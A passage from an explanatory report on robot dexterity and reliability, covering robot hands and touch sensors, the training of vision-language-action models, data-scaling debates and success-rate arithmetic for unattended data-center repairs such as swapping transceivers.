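where µ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the total angle of the bends in radians. With µ at 0.1 and bends that add up to 180 degrees, only 73% of the pull reaches the finger. If the object pushes the finger back instead, friction works in the other direction, and the tension at the finger can reach 137% of the tension at the motor. So a motor reading alone doesn't determine how hard the finger is pressing, and the error changes as the finger bends.

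Tendons also stretch and need adjusting, and extra joints are useful only if the operator or controller can coordinate them. In 2008, Holson, who proposed the household tasks that Physical Intelligence attempted, worked on a robot with a 22-degree-of-freedom hand on one arm and a large two-fingered gripper on the other. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he recalls that controlling the hand and keeping its cables at the right tension were both "crazy hard". He used the gripper for most teleoperated tasks.

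### The new Atlas hand

Boston Dynamics showed a new hand for its humanoid robot, Atlas, on October 1, 2026. It has four fingers and 13 degrees of freedom, four in the thumb and three in each of the others. The previous version had three fingers and seven degrees of freedom.

To test whether the Atlas robot's hand needed a little finger, employees fastened their own little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do, according to *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* (Fokin, 2026). The engineers decided that the benefit didn't justify raising the total number of motors from 13 to 16.

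The hand's motors are replaceable modules in the joints. Gubailovsky reports in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида* that all 13 are identical and that no fragile cables cross the joints. One kind of spare motor therefore fits every joint. The hand can bear a load of more than 45 kg, although the engineers slightly reduced its grip force because earlier versions were stronger than necessary.

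In the company's video, Atlas fits a bit into an electric drill, presses the button and drills into wood. It also turns a small nut onto a bolt with its fingertips, spins a drumstick and moves two golf balls around in one hand (Kim, 2026, *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화*). An open-and-close gripper can't easily do any of these things. But the video doesn't show how often the robot fails, and the company has only run its first experiments in moving skills from simulation to the real hand.

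Boston Dynamics gave up some humanlike dexterity for strength and easier repair. On a page about its previous hand, the company wrote that an Atlas hand must handle heavy objects and survive if the robot hits it on a table or falls over. "Hands are a ruthless design trade-off," Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behavior, told IEEE Spectrum. In *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) quotes the magazine's view that hands which squeeze everything into a human shape end up very fragile, very expensive or both, and are for now good only for research and demonstrations.

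The Atlas hand is slightly larger than an average human hand. That is fine for using a drill but would be a handicap at a crowded network switch, where even human fingers are too thick. A repair robot might do better with a humanlike hand on one arm and a narrow gripper on the other, or with swappable tools.

### Cheaper hands

Cotra wanted to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand at any price. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* suggests that the Sharpa Wave is nearly such a hand, describing it as close to a human hand in dexterity and sensing, though not in strength, robustness or ease of manufacture. One Sharpa hand costs more than $50,000, compared with $3,000 for each arm that Physical Intelligence buys. But that is far below the $100 million in Cotra's example, and prices could fall as production grows.

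Research labs have also published much cheaper designs. The table gives the overview's approximate figures. A "powered" degree of freedom has its own motor, while a passive one moves along with another joint or bends when something pushes it.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRAFT | 15 powered, 5 passive | $600 |
| RUKA | 6 powered, 15 in total | under $1,300 |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | $1,500 |
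| LEAP v2 | 8 powered | $2,000 |
| LEAP v2 Advanced | 22 | $3,000 |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 powered | over $50,000 |

These prices aren't fully comparable, since Sharpa and Linkerbot sell finished hands, while labs can build the others themselves from published plans. A cheap hand can also cost more in the long run if it breaks often.

The LEAP Hand comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Its designer, Shaw, calls the LEAP series the most widely used platform for research on dexterous manipulation (*Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands*, 2026). The first version has motors in its joints, which keeps it simple. The second combines rigid and soft parts, which Shaw says makes it exceptionally strong and durable, but it is much bigger than a human hand. Size also affects the software, because a controller can learn more easily from videos of people if the robot's hand has roughly human proportions.

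A hand with passive joints needs fewer motors and can still be useful. Even in a human finger, the last joint usually can't move independently. A hand with six motors and flexible fingers can close around many different shapes, but it has less control over the object it's holding. Such a hand may be able to pick up a server part but not start a screw.

The overview predicts that within five years, capable hands will cost a few thousand dollars. If so, the price of hands would hardly limit repair robots in 2036. Reliability is harder to predict, because robot hands break easily and don't heal. According to Koetsier's *Neo’s amazing new hands*, 1X says it has run Neo's wrist joints for more than two million cycles under load, but that figure doesn't cover the fingers and their tendons.

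### How robots sense touch

Most touch sensors for robots measure either pressure or the shape of a dent.

A pressure-based sensor is a grid of small cells. In many designs, squeezing a cell changes its electrical resistance or its ability to store charge. Other designs bury tiny air-pressure chips in rubber. The cells can be thin enough to cover a palm as well as the fingertips, and the new Atlas hand has pressure sensors in both places.

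The simplest cells measure only how hard something presses straight in, which is a poor way to predict slipping. Suppose a finger presses on a metal part with 20 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.3. The part will slip if the sideways force exceeds 6 newtons. A simple cell would read 20 newtons whether the sideways force was 1 newton or 5.9, so the controller would get no warning that the part was about to slip.

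A three-axis cell also measures sideways force in two directions. ROBOTIS, which makes robot parts, describes a research hand called MIDAS with 283 of these cells. The touch system in Robonaut 2, a humanoid that NASA sent to the International Space Station in 2011, already measured contact force, sideways force and slip, according to NASA's *Advanced Humanoid Robotic Hand Technologies*.

A camera-based touch sensor has a soft, clear pad with an opaque coating on the outside. Small lamps light the coating from behind, and a camera inside the finger photographs it. When an object presses into the pad, the shading changes, and software converts it into a map of the dent. Dots on the pad shift when the object drags on it, so they can show sideways force.

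These sensors capture fine detail. With a camera of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and a pad 2 cm across, each pixel covers 0.02 mm, fine enough to show the edge of a connector and the angle at which the robot is holding it. But the camera and lamps need space behind the pad, and the soft surface wears. The camera can also be too slow for some signals. At 60 frames a second, it can follow vibrations only up to 30 cycles per second, whereas the Pacinian corpuscles in human skin are most sensitive at a few hundred. A pressure cell can take readings much faster.

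By one count, the best robot fingertips have begun to match human skin in their number of touch sensors. The Sharpa Wave has roughly 1,000 touch-sensing points per fingertip, about the same as the number of receptors Brooks cites for a human fingertip. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* gives a much higher human figure, 2,500 per square centimeter. Part of the difference may come from whether people count receptors or nerve fibers, since one fiber can serve several receptors. Neither number is a good measure of quality. Skin combines several types of receptor, covers the whole hand and grows back.

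A repair robot has more trouble working out what a force means than detecting it. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that the Figure 03 humanoid's fingertips can detect forces as small as three grams, about 0.03 newtons. Pulling out an unlatched transceiver may take up to 12.5 newtons, more than 400 times as much. But the robot also has to work out, for example, whether the module has caught on its latch or a neighboring cable is pushing against the gripper.

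### The teleoperation test

The most direct way to test whether a robot's body or its software is the limit is to replace the software with a person. A skilled operator steers the robot through a task, and then the software attempts the same task on the same robot, with the parts in the same starting positions.

| Operator | Controller | Likely limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Fails | Software |
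| Fails | Fails | The body, or what the operator can see and feel |
| Fails | Succeeds | The steering equipment |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Neither, for this task |

When the operator succeeds, it is hard to dispute that the motors, fingers and cameras were good enough for a human to do the job with them. Since around 2000, for example, surgeons have used the da Vinci robot to sew stitches inside patients with small two-jawed instruments, even though most versions gave them no sense of force. They learned to judge the tension by watching the thread and the tissue. This works less well for repair because a hard connector doesn't visibly stretch.

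Failure is harder to interpret, because an operator who fails at a connector might succeed on the same robot with better control equipment. In a common setup, the operator moves one copy of the robot by hand and a second copy follows. In another, the operator wears a headset and holds a pair of controllers. Holson points out that there is no good standard way to let operators feel the forces on the robot, and that they struggle to do more with several fingers than open and close them. From videos, he guessed that robots trained this way are accurate to within about 1 to 3 cm, and he thinks the steering is more likely to cause that error than the learned model.

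Researchers can check this by changing one thing at a time. They could add force feedback for the operator and repeat the task, or take the gripper off the robot and have the person hold it like a pair of tongs. If the person can plug in the connector with the hand-held gripper but not by teleoperation, the gripper's shape isn't the problem, and the arm or the steering equipment probably is.

A controller can sometimes do more than the operator who demonstrates the task. One that only copies demonstrations will usually inherit the operator's weaknesses, but one that also practices by trial and error can improve on the operator's performance. A controller can also use force readings that the operator never feels.

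Success rates are more informative than a single success. Suppose operators complete a repair in 95 of 100 attempts and the controller completes 60. The software then accounts for the gap of 35 percentage points. The operators' five failures could come from the robot's body, the steering equipment or the operators' mistakes. If the operators complete only 65, better software might help very little until somebody changes the robot. Developers should also count the operators' failures, because developers may delete bad recordings before training, which makes it look as if the operators always succeed.

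### What the Robot Olympics results show

Holson's household tasks come close to this test. To win a medal, a robot has to do the task autonomously in an uncut video played at normal speed, and it may take up to ten times as long as Holson did. One successful attempt is enough. Holson chose the tasks himself, so companies are less able to show only what already works.

Holson also said in advance that he thought robots lacked force feedback at the wrist, fine finger control, a sense of touch and precision. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of the tasks anyway, including going through a self-closing door. To use the key, the robot had to turn it to the right angle without putting it down. However, it picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted a person to drop a whole key ring into its hand.

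Scientific American counted 11 completed tasks, which appear to include peeling an orange. The robot broke the rules by using a metal tool to peel it, and Physical Intelligence doesn't count that task as a success, which leaves ten.

The robot succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task on average. The comparison model, which lacked broad robot training, got 9% of the way on the same robot body, so the whole improvement came from software.

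Most of the remaining failures are probably software failures too. People steered the same kind of robot through each task to record the training data, so the robot was physically able to do every task. Physical Intelligence doesn't report how often its operators succeeded, so we can't say how much of the 48% failure rate a perfect controller would remove. The company says it didn't try everything that could raise the success rate, such as having the robot practice.

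However, the robot's body made two of the gold-medal tasks impossible regardless of training: hanging up the dress shirt and peeling the orange without a tool.

Less than four months later, a Chinese company solved one of them. Xingdong Era's robot peeled an orange with its hands alone, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The company also reported that its robot was 25% faster with the key. The announcement didn't include success rates, so the robot may well have been less reliable. But peeling the orange seems to have required a different hand rather than a breakthrough in robotics.

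These results support Cotra's suspicion that "bad brains" are the larger problem, at least for household tasks. They are weaker evidence about repair, which leaves far less room for error than spreading peanut butter. Inserting a key is a closer comparison, because the key has to enter a narrow slot at the right angle. But a lock is firmly mounted and in plain view, and the robot won't break anything around it if it misses.

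### When touch makes a difference

The Robot Olympics results show that robots can do many tasks without touch sensors. Physical Intelligence didn't run the same tasks with the sensors added, so the results can't show how much touch would have helped.

A fair comparison would keep the robot, task and training recordings the same and remove only the touch signal. Touch sensors usually come in soft pads, which improve the grip and add compliance even when the sensor is off, so the robot without touch should have the same pads. Researchers also have to train its controller without the signal from the start. A controller that has learned to rely on touch may fail badly without it, even if another controller could have learned the task from cameras alone.

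The woman in Johansson's match experiment had relied on touch all her life and had no time to adapt to numb fingertips, so the experiment doesn't show how well she could have learned to manage without touch. Mir and Valero-Cuevas's counterexample suggests that touch matters less, but it comes from simulation, and simulators are least reliable when surfaces stick and slip.

For repair, it's more useful to ask which sensor could catch which mistake. In replacing a transceiver:

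- **Finding the pull tab** mainly needs a camera. Touch might help if cables hide the tab completely.
- **Pulling the module out** needs a force reading, but not necessarily at the fingertips. A sensor in the wrist could easily tell a closed latch from an open one.
- **Keeping hold of the module** is where fingertip sensors could help most. Tang and colleagues blamed many of their failed insertions partly on connectors shifting in the gripper, and a three-axis or camera-based sensor could detect that shift while it happens.
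- **Pushing the new module in** needs force and torque readings, which again can come from the wrist. Compliance can correct some errors without any sensor.
- **Avoiding the neighboring cables** might require sensors along the outside of the gripper. Fingertip sensors wouldn't notice a fiber caught behind a knuckle.

A robot doesn't always need touch to handle a connector that shifts in its grip. Shen and colleagues' robot corrected for the shift by showing each connector to a fixed camera. This works if the robot has room to hold the connector up to a camera and the connector doesn't move again afterward. It wouldn't help if the connector slipped when it was already halfway into a socket deep inside a server, where the camera can't see it and the wrist sensor can't distinguish slipping in the grip from sliding into the socket.

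## How robots learn manual skills and how reliable they are

A sensor that detects a slipping connector helps only if the controller responds correctly. Engineers can program the response, as they did for Microsoft's transceiver robot, but most companies that attempt difficult handwork now train a robot foundation model instead. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, surveyed what autonomous robots could do in 2026 and found that every leading company working on the hardest tasks starts from a broadly trained model. Whether this approach can produce a capable repair robot within ten years depends largely on how much data it needs and how often the finished robot fails.

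### Training a robot foundation model

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that takes in images and words and puts out movements. Physical Intelligence released a similar model, π0.7, in April and has disclosed more about how it works. Developers generally build such a model in five steps:

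1. They start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 builds on Google's Gemma 3, which has four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The robot recordings then don't have to teach the model what a screwdriver looks like.
2. They record demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands many times a second.
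3. They train the model on recordings of many tasks and many robots together. Given the images and a written instruction, the model has to predict the operator's next movements.
4. They adapt the model to one robot or task with a smaller set of demonstrations.
5. They let the robot practice, and use the results to improve the model further.

Physical Intelligence annotates each recording with how well the attempt went, to keep π0.7 from copying its operators' weaknesses. The model can then learn from poor and even failed attempts, and when the robot performs a task, its instructions specify a good attempt.

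The fourth step now takes fairly little time and data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the on-robot version of Google's July model could adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If a new transceiver design also needed 200 examples, each two minutes long, one operator could record the examples for 50 designs in a little over eight working weeks.

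Developers alternate between recording demonstrations and testing. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers who collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on their robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a San Francisco company, did this for four days, and its two-armed robot can now smooth the rough edges of spacers that go into robots of the same kind.

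Adapting a model to control movement may weaken its general reasoning, according to *World Action Agent* (2026). Google divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the instruction, breaks the job into steps and tracks progress, while the vision-language-action model moves the arms. In a data center, the planning model might read the repair ticket and decide to try reseating a transceiver before replacing it, and the vision-language-action model would pull it out.

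### From camera images to movement

A robot's motors may need new commands 50 or more times a second. A model with billions of parameters is usually too slow to supply them one at a time, so it predicts a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, such as the arm's next 50 positions over one second. The robot carries out part of the chunk, takes new pictures and predicts again. In π0.7, a separate part of the model with 860 million parameters generates the chunks.

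The simplest way to train this part is regression, which minimizes the average error of the predictions. Regression can go badly wrong when there are two good ways to do something. If half the operators pass a cable on the left and half pass it on the right, the path with the smallest average error runs down the middle, into the cable.

A method called flow matching avoids this problem. During training, a computer mixes a demonstrated burst, *a*, with random numbers, *n*:

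x = (1 − t) × n + t × a

Here *t* runs from 0, which gives pure noise, to 1, which gives the demonstration. The network receives *x*, *t* and the camera images, and learns to predict a − n, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot is working, the network starts with new random numbers and shifts them in small steps in the predicted direction until they form a usable movement. Depending on the starting numbers, the movement passes to the left or right of the cable, and rarely runs into it.

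*Show-Harness* (2026) lists several alternatives. In one, the model chooses each movement from a fixed set, much as a language model chooses its next word. World-action models choose movements and also predict how the scene will change as the robot moves.

Working in bursts makes contact riskier. If a robot moves at 1 cm per second and carries on for half a second before it looks again, it can push 5 mm past the point where a connector catches. This adds 10 newtons of force on a soft mount with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimeter, but would add 500 on a stiff arm at 100 newtons per millimeter, far above NVIDIA's limit of 40. A robot that plugs in connectors therefore still needs compliance or a fast force controller that can interrupt the burst.

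Most of the early customers in Physical Intelligence's program ran the model in the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connections. A robot that repairs network switches shouldn't depend on the network it is repairing, so it would need a model small enough to run on the robot or a separate connection.

### Learning by trial and error

A robot that only copies demonstrations tends to recover poorly from its own mistakes, because operators mostly record attempts that go well. If the robot drifts a few millimeters off course, it may reach a position that isn't in its data, which makes its next prediction worse.

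In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself, and a person or a program scores the result. Training then makes movements more likely if they led to a better result than expected, and less likely if they led to a worse one. The robot can also discover ways to recover from mistakes.

Learning from practice used to be slow for a large model. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a faster method for precise work. It extracts a compact signal from the large model and uses that signal to learn while the robot practices. According to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Physical Intelligence News & Updates*, robots adapted within hours and worked up to three times faster on tasks such as using a screwdriver and inserting cables.

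In transceiver repair, the link's status could provide the score. At 27 seconds each, a thousand insertions on a spare switch would take seven and a half hours. But the scores for flapping links could arrive too late to be of much use.

Google also used a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, to develop Gemini Robotics 2.5. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, reports that Argon turned images of real places into realistic simulations and generated thousands of variations for the robot to practice on. Argon also analyzed videos of failed attempts, suggested causes and tested possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. Cotra expects AI to speed up robotics in roughly this way, although 智东西 doesn't estimate the time saved.

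### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots have far too little data to become dexterous soon. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he explained how he calculated a "100,000-year data gap". He estimated how much text is on the internet, then worked out that one person would take about 100,000 years to read it all. At 250 words a minute, day and night, that comes to about 13 trillion words.

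The largest collections of robot data are tiny by comparison. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a 2026 model cited in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), was trained on more than 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of real robot movement. By Goldberg's measure, that collection would have to grow almost 9,000-fold.

His comparison treats an hour of robot work as equal to an hour of reading. The hour of robot work could be worth more, because a robot records several streams of video along with its own movements, or less, because much of that video shows nothing new. The comparison also assumes that robots need at least as much data as language models. Goldberg expects them to need much more, because he considers physical work more complex. But a model built on Gemma has already learned from a lot of text, so it mainly has to learn movement from the robot recordings.

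The gap is measured in years of experience, which many robots can collect at the same time. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of experience in ten years, and 100,000 robots would do it in one. Under the growth Cotra imagines, in which 10,000 robots are built in the first year and production doubles every year, the total would pass 100,000 years during the fourth year if none of the robots ever stopped.

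Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation produces only eight hours of data. Collecting 100,000 years of data this way would take about 438,000 people working full time for a year. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion, not including the cost of the robots. The largest technology companies could afford this if they were confident it would work.

There are three main ways to collect data faster. The first is simulation, which Goldberg says works well for running and backflips but not for useful work with the hands. Gemini 4 Argon's simulated practice, combined with real demonstrations, has since helped robots adapt to new scenes and objects. But adding new lighting, objects and layouts to a simulator doesn't correct its errors about friction.

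Robots can also learn from video of people. Goldberg objects that a flat picture doesn't record the exact movements of a hand in three dimensions. In December 2025, however, Physical Intelligence reported that the ability to learn robot tasks from human video emerged as its models grew. The video company Runway has a robot model, Praxis-1, that learns mainly from video shot by an onlooker rather than from teleoperated demonstrations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026). *World Action Agent* notes that such models typically still need robot data to connect their predictions with what a particular robot can do. Video also leaves out force, as Brooks complained.

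Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots at work. Engineers would use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell, and it would then collect data on the job, as Waymo's cars do. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, does the same with robots that sort packages. This is close to Levine's flywheel, although Levine is much more optimistic about how soon it will work.

Working robots mostly repeat tasks they can already do, so a robot would learn little about fiber connectors from a million hours of folding towels. Repair robots would at least encounter relevant problems, and sharing data between sites would help with rare ones. At the hypothetical site with 55 link failures a day, a fault that accounts for one in 10,000 repairs would occur about twice a year, but across 500 such sites it would occur almost three times a day.

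Goldberg said in the interview that humanoids would not be performing surgery or serving as butlers within ten years, and that the skilled trades were "very safe". He also said that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. That looks too pessimistic about glasses in general, because Epoch AI describes a Figure robot that moves glasses, bowls and plates between a sink, a dishwasher and cabinets. The data gap is a good reason to doubt that robots will improve as suddenly as chatbots did, but it is much weaker evidence about a robot that only has to repair a few kinds of hardware.

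### Evidence for broad training

Robots would need less data for each new task if they could reuse what they had learned from other tasks. The Toyota Research Institute tested this by training a model on a broad range of tasks, adapting it to each test task, and comparing it with models trained on only one task. The comparison covered 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. According to Epoch AI, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

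Tests with few attempts can easily mislead. To reliably tell a robot that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, researchers need about 200 attempts with each. Toyota's comparison is therefore much stronger evidence than a typical demonstration, though most of it comes from simulation. The model also had some training on the tasks tested, so the comparison can't show how it would handle a fault that nobody had demonstrated.

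Some evidence suggests that robots can work in unfamiliar places after training in a moderate number of others. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, on data from about 104 homes. Epoch AI reports that its performance in unfamiliar homes approached that of a model trained in those homes. Data halls probably resemble each other more than homes do, so a large cloud company might be able to collect varied enough training data from its own buildings.

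Unfamiliar movements are harder than unfamiliar places. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives scores from 0 to 1 for how far an older model got through its tasks:

| Type of test | Progress score |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar conditions | 0.83 |
| Changed appearance | 0.81 |
| New instructions | 0.76 |
| New tasks | 0.70 |
| New movements | 0.54 |

A repair robot with these strengths would handle a switch in a different color better than a latch that opens in an unfamiliar way.

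Newer models may be narrowing this gap. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports "the first signs" that the model can combine skills from different tasks to solve new problems. The model used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot that had never been recorded folding laundry. *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes promising results on untrained tasks from only about 5,000 hours of robot experience, equivalent to roughly seven months of continuous operation.

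Researchers are also making the models much larger. *ScaleVLA* (2026) scales this type of model to 552 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as π0.7. A model that large would be very hard to fit on board a robot.

General-purpose controllers still fail most of the time on tests that cover a wide range of tasks. In December 2026, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led the simulated part of the RoboDojo benchmark with an average success rate of 36.05%. It ranked ahead of models from NVIDIA, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

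### What robots could do in 2026

Epoch AI's survey looks at individual tasks, which makes it easier to relate to repair than a benchmark average. It uses five levels:

1. At the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. A task with significant limits in the lab is one where robots have some of the skills, but only under severe constraints.
3. Once a task is validated in the lab, robots can do most of it fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
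4. In pilot deployment, robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
5. In production deployment, they do it commercially and meet the required standards of safety and quality.

The survey's industrial tasks range from the first level to the fifth:

| Task | Level |
| --- | --- |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab |
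| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab |
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment |

Of the tasks in Epoch AI's survey, connecting cables inside a PC is the closest to server repair. The robot has to plug at least three kinds of cable into components already mounted in a standard desktop case, and the computer then has to start. At the time of the survey, no robot had attempted the whole task.

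Robots had done better with sockets in plain view. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of connector (a USB stick, HDMI, DisplayPort and USB-C) with 100% success, but took 27 seconds each time. That speed hardly matters when the alternative is waiting two days for a technician to fix a link, though it would be far too slow for many assembly lines. The experiment's greater weakness is that the connectors were rigid, with no cable pulling on them.

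The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. It claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability. This is among the best evidence that robots can handle a connector whose cable twists and sags. However, the figure comes from the company, and a factory can place each battery pack in much the same position. At a network switch, a robot would also have to work around neighboring cables.

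For the small-object task, Epoch AI required objects that the robot had never handled, such as a different kind of key, and nobody had met that condition. A robot from Skild AI put wireless earbuds into their charging case and straightened them when they were crooked, but only with one product. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe in 70% of attempts at an easy version of the task, after 2,000 demonstrations, and in 40% of attempts at a messier version, after 3,000. ByteDance's robot threaded laces in 83% of attempts.

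Epoch AI considers this lack of transfer the main bottleneck in robotics. A robot that can use only one key isn't worth much, because a factory could build a simpler machine for that job. But a transceiver robot only needs to handle the tens of transceiver designs in a large data center, so limited transfer may be enough.

Warehouse picking shows that robots can work well when the task is simple and the place is designed around them. Amazon's Vulcan robot handles thousands of kinds of items, from books to bags of candy, at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle something. Based on interviews with roboticists, Epoch AI estimates that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Hong and colleagues want to give data center robots similar advantages by changing the hardware they work on.

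Gemini Robotics 2.5 appeared after the survey. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These are relative increases, so a rise of 100% could mean going from 40% to 80%. 智东西 lists some of the results:

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
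| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold a pair of pants | 0% | 40% |

Google DeepMind advertises "human-level dexterity" on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page, but the model fails to fold pants three times out of five, far more often than a person would. Still, the baseline never succeeded at five of these seven tasks, and several of the new model's success rates would already be useful under supervision.

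The July version, Gemini Robotics 2, was tested on a task closer to repair. It succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions with a two-fingered gripper, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. With a five-fingered Sharpa hand, the model sealed a ziplock bag in only 40% of attempts, and *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports 44% for tying a trash bag. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since bags, unlike sockets, are floppy. But these results give no reason to replace the gripper with a hand for transceivers.

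Google also tested version 2.5 on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from a bin into trays in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a tray of ten would be entirely correct about 66% of the time.

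Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, said the model performed only slightly worse when the robot moved to the real line. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the result is encouraging for repair, because a live data hall also differs from the lab where a robot trains.

### Running for a day without help

A robot at an unattended site must succeed at a task once and then keep succeeding without human help. DYNA Robotics ran one of its robots for 24 hours without human intervention. The robot folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. Later, the company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers over three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

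A full day without help is impressive compared with the short, edited videos that robot companies often release, but it doesn't show whether the robot could run for months or would need help within a week. A robot that needs help once a week on average would still get through about 87% of days without it. The towel figures cover a longer period, but they measure quality rather than how often somebody had to step in.

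Napkins are also more forgiving than connectors. A badly folded one does no harm to the next, and somebody can simply fold it again.

### From single steps to a whole repair

Success rates for single steps can make a robot seem much more reliable than it would be at a complete repair. Replacing a transceiver could easily take 20 steps if each cable push, grip and check counts separately. If every step has to work and failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete the replacement about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

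Retries greatly improve reliability. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can retry once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Its success rate over 20 steps is then 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

| Success rate per step | Whole repair, no retries | Whole repair, one retry per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
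| 99.9% | 98% | 99.998% |

If a robot succeeds at a step 99% of the time, allowing one retry raises the success rate to 99.99%, provided the robot notices every failure, the failure does no damage, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Under Brooks's rule of thumb, engineers would need about two decades to gain those two extra nines by improving the robot itself.

Robots still have difficulty noticing their failures. If the robot that succeeds at 95% of steps noticed only half of its failures, its success rate for the whole repair would fall from 95% to about 59%. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's planning model scored 91.3% at finding key moments in a task but 57.4% at classifying progress. A network switch can show whether the link works, but not whether the gripper has trapped a neighboring cable.

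Damage limits the value of retries even more. If one failure in ten breaks something, a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps would cause damage in about one repair in ten, however good its second attempts were. Google says a new mechanism in Gemini Robotics 2.5, which corrects movements as the robot makes them, raised the rate of safely completed tasks near obstacles by 33%. That could help around live fibers, although a robot handling transceivers often has to push cables aside instead of avoiding them.

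Failures may also have a lasting cause, such as a black pull tab that the cameras can't find in the dark. If one in five failures at each step recurred on every attempt, unlimited retries could raise the success rate for the whole repair to no more than about 82%. The robot would have to try something different, perhaps turning on a lamp or approaching from another side. A planning model could help if it can identify why the first attempt failed.

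Suppose the imaginary site with 55 link failures a day gets one technician visit a month, and the operator wants no more than one unfinished repair waiting at each visit. An unattended robot would do about 1,650 repairs between visits. To meet that target without retries, it could fail at only one step in 33,000. With one ideal retry per step, it could fail at about one in 180, which is close to DYNA's failure rate with napkins.

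The operator might also accept more unfinished repairs. If the robot completes 98% of them, 33 of the site's 100,000 links would be down by the end of the month. That may be acceptable for ordinary servers, but an AI cluster might need more frequent visits.

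## Repair work in data centers

Besides network links, data centers have processors, memory, drives, fans and power supplies that fail, as do the pumps and transformers that serve a whole building. Repairs range from restarting a program to hiring a crane, so whether a site could run unattended depends on how often each kind is needed.

### From a restart to a new transformer

The table lists the main repairs, roughly from the easiest for a machine to the hardest.

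| Repair | Typical fault | What the job involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restart | A program crashes or a processor hangs | A command over the network |
| Power cycle | A server stops responding | A remote power switch, or a finger on a button |
| Reseat | Poor contact in a transceiver, card or memory module | Pulling the part out and pushing it back in |
| Swap a module | A dead drive, fan, power supply or transceiver | The same movements, plus fetching the right spare |
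| Replace a cable | A damaged fiber | Tracing the old cable and threading a new one past its neighbors |
| Open a server | A failed processor, memory module or motherboard | Sliding the server out and removing covers, screws and heat sinks |
| Mend a coolant leak | A cracked hose or worn seal | Closing valves, draining, replacing the part, refilling and testing |
| Replace a transformer | Failed insulation | Cutting off high voltage and lifting several tons |

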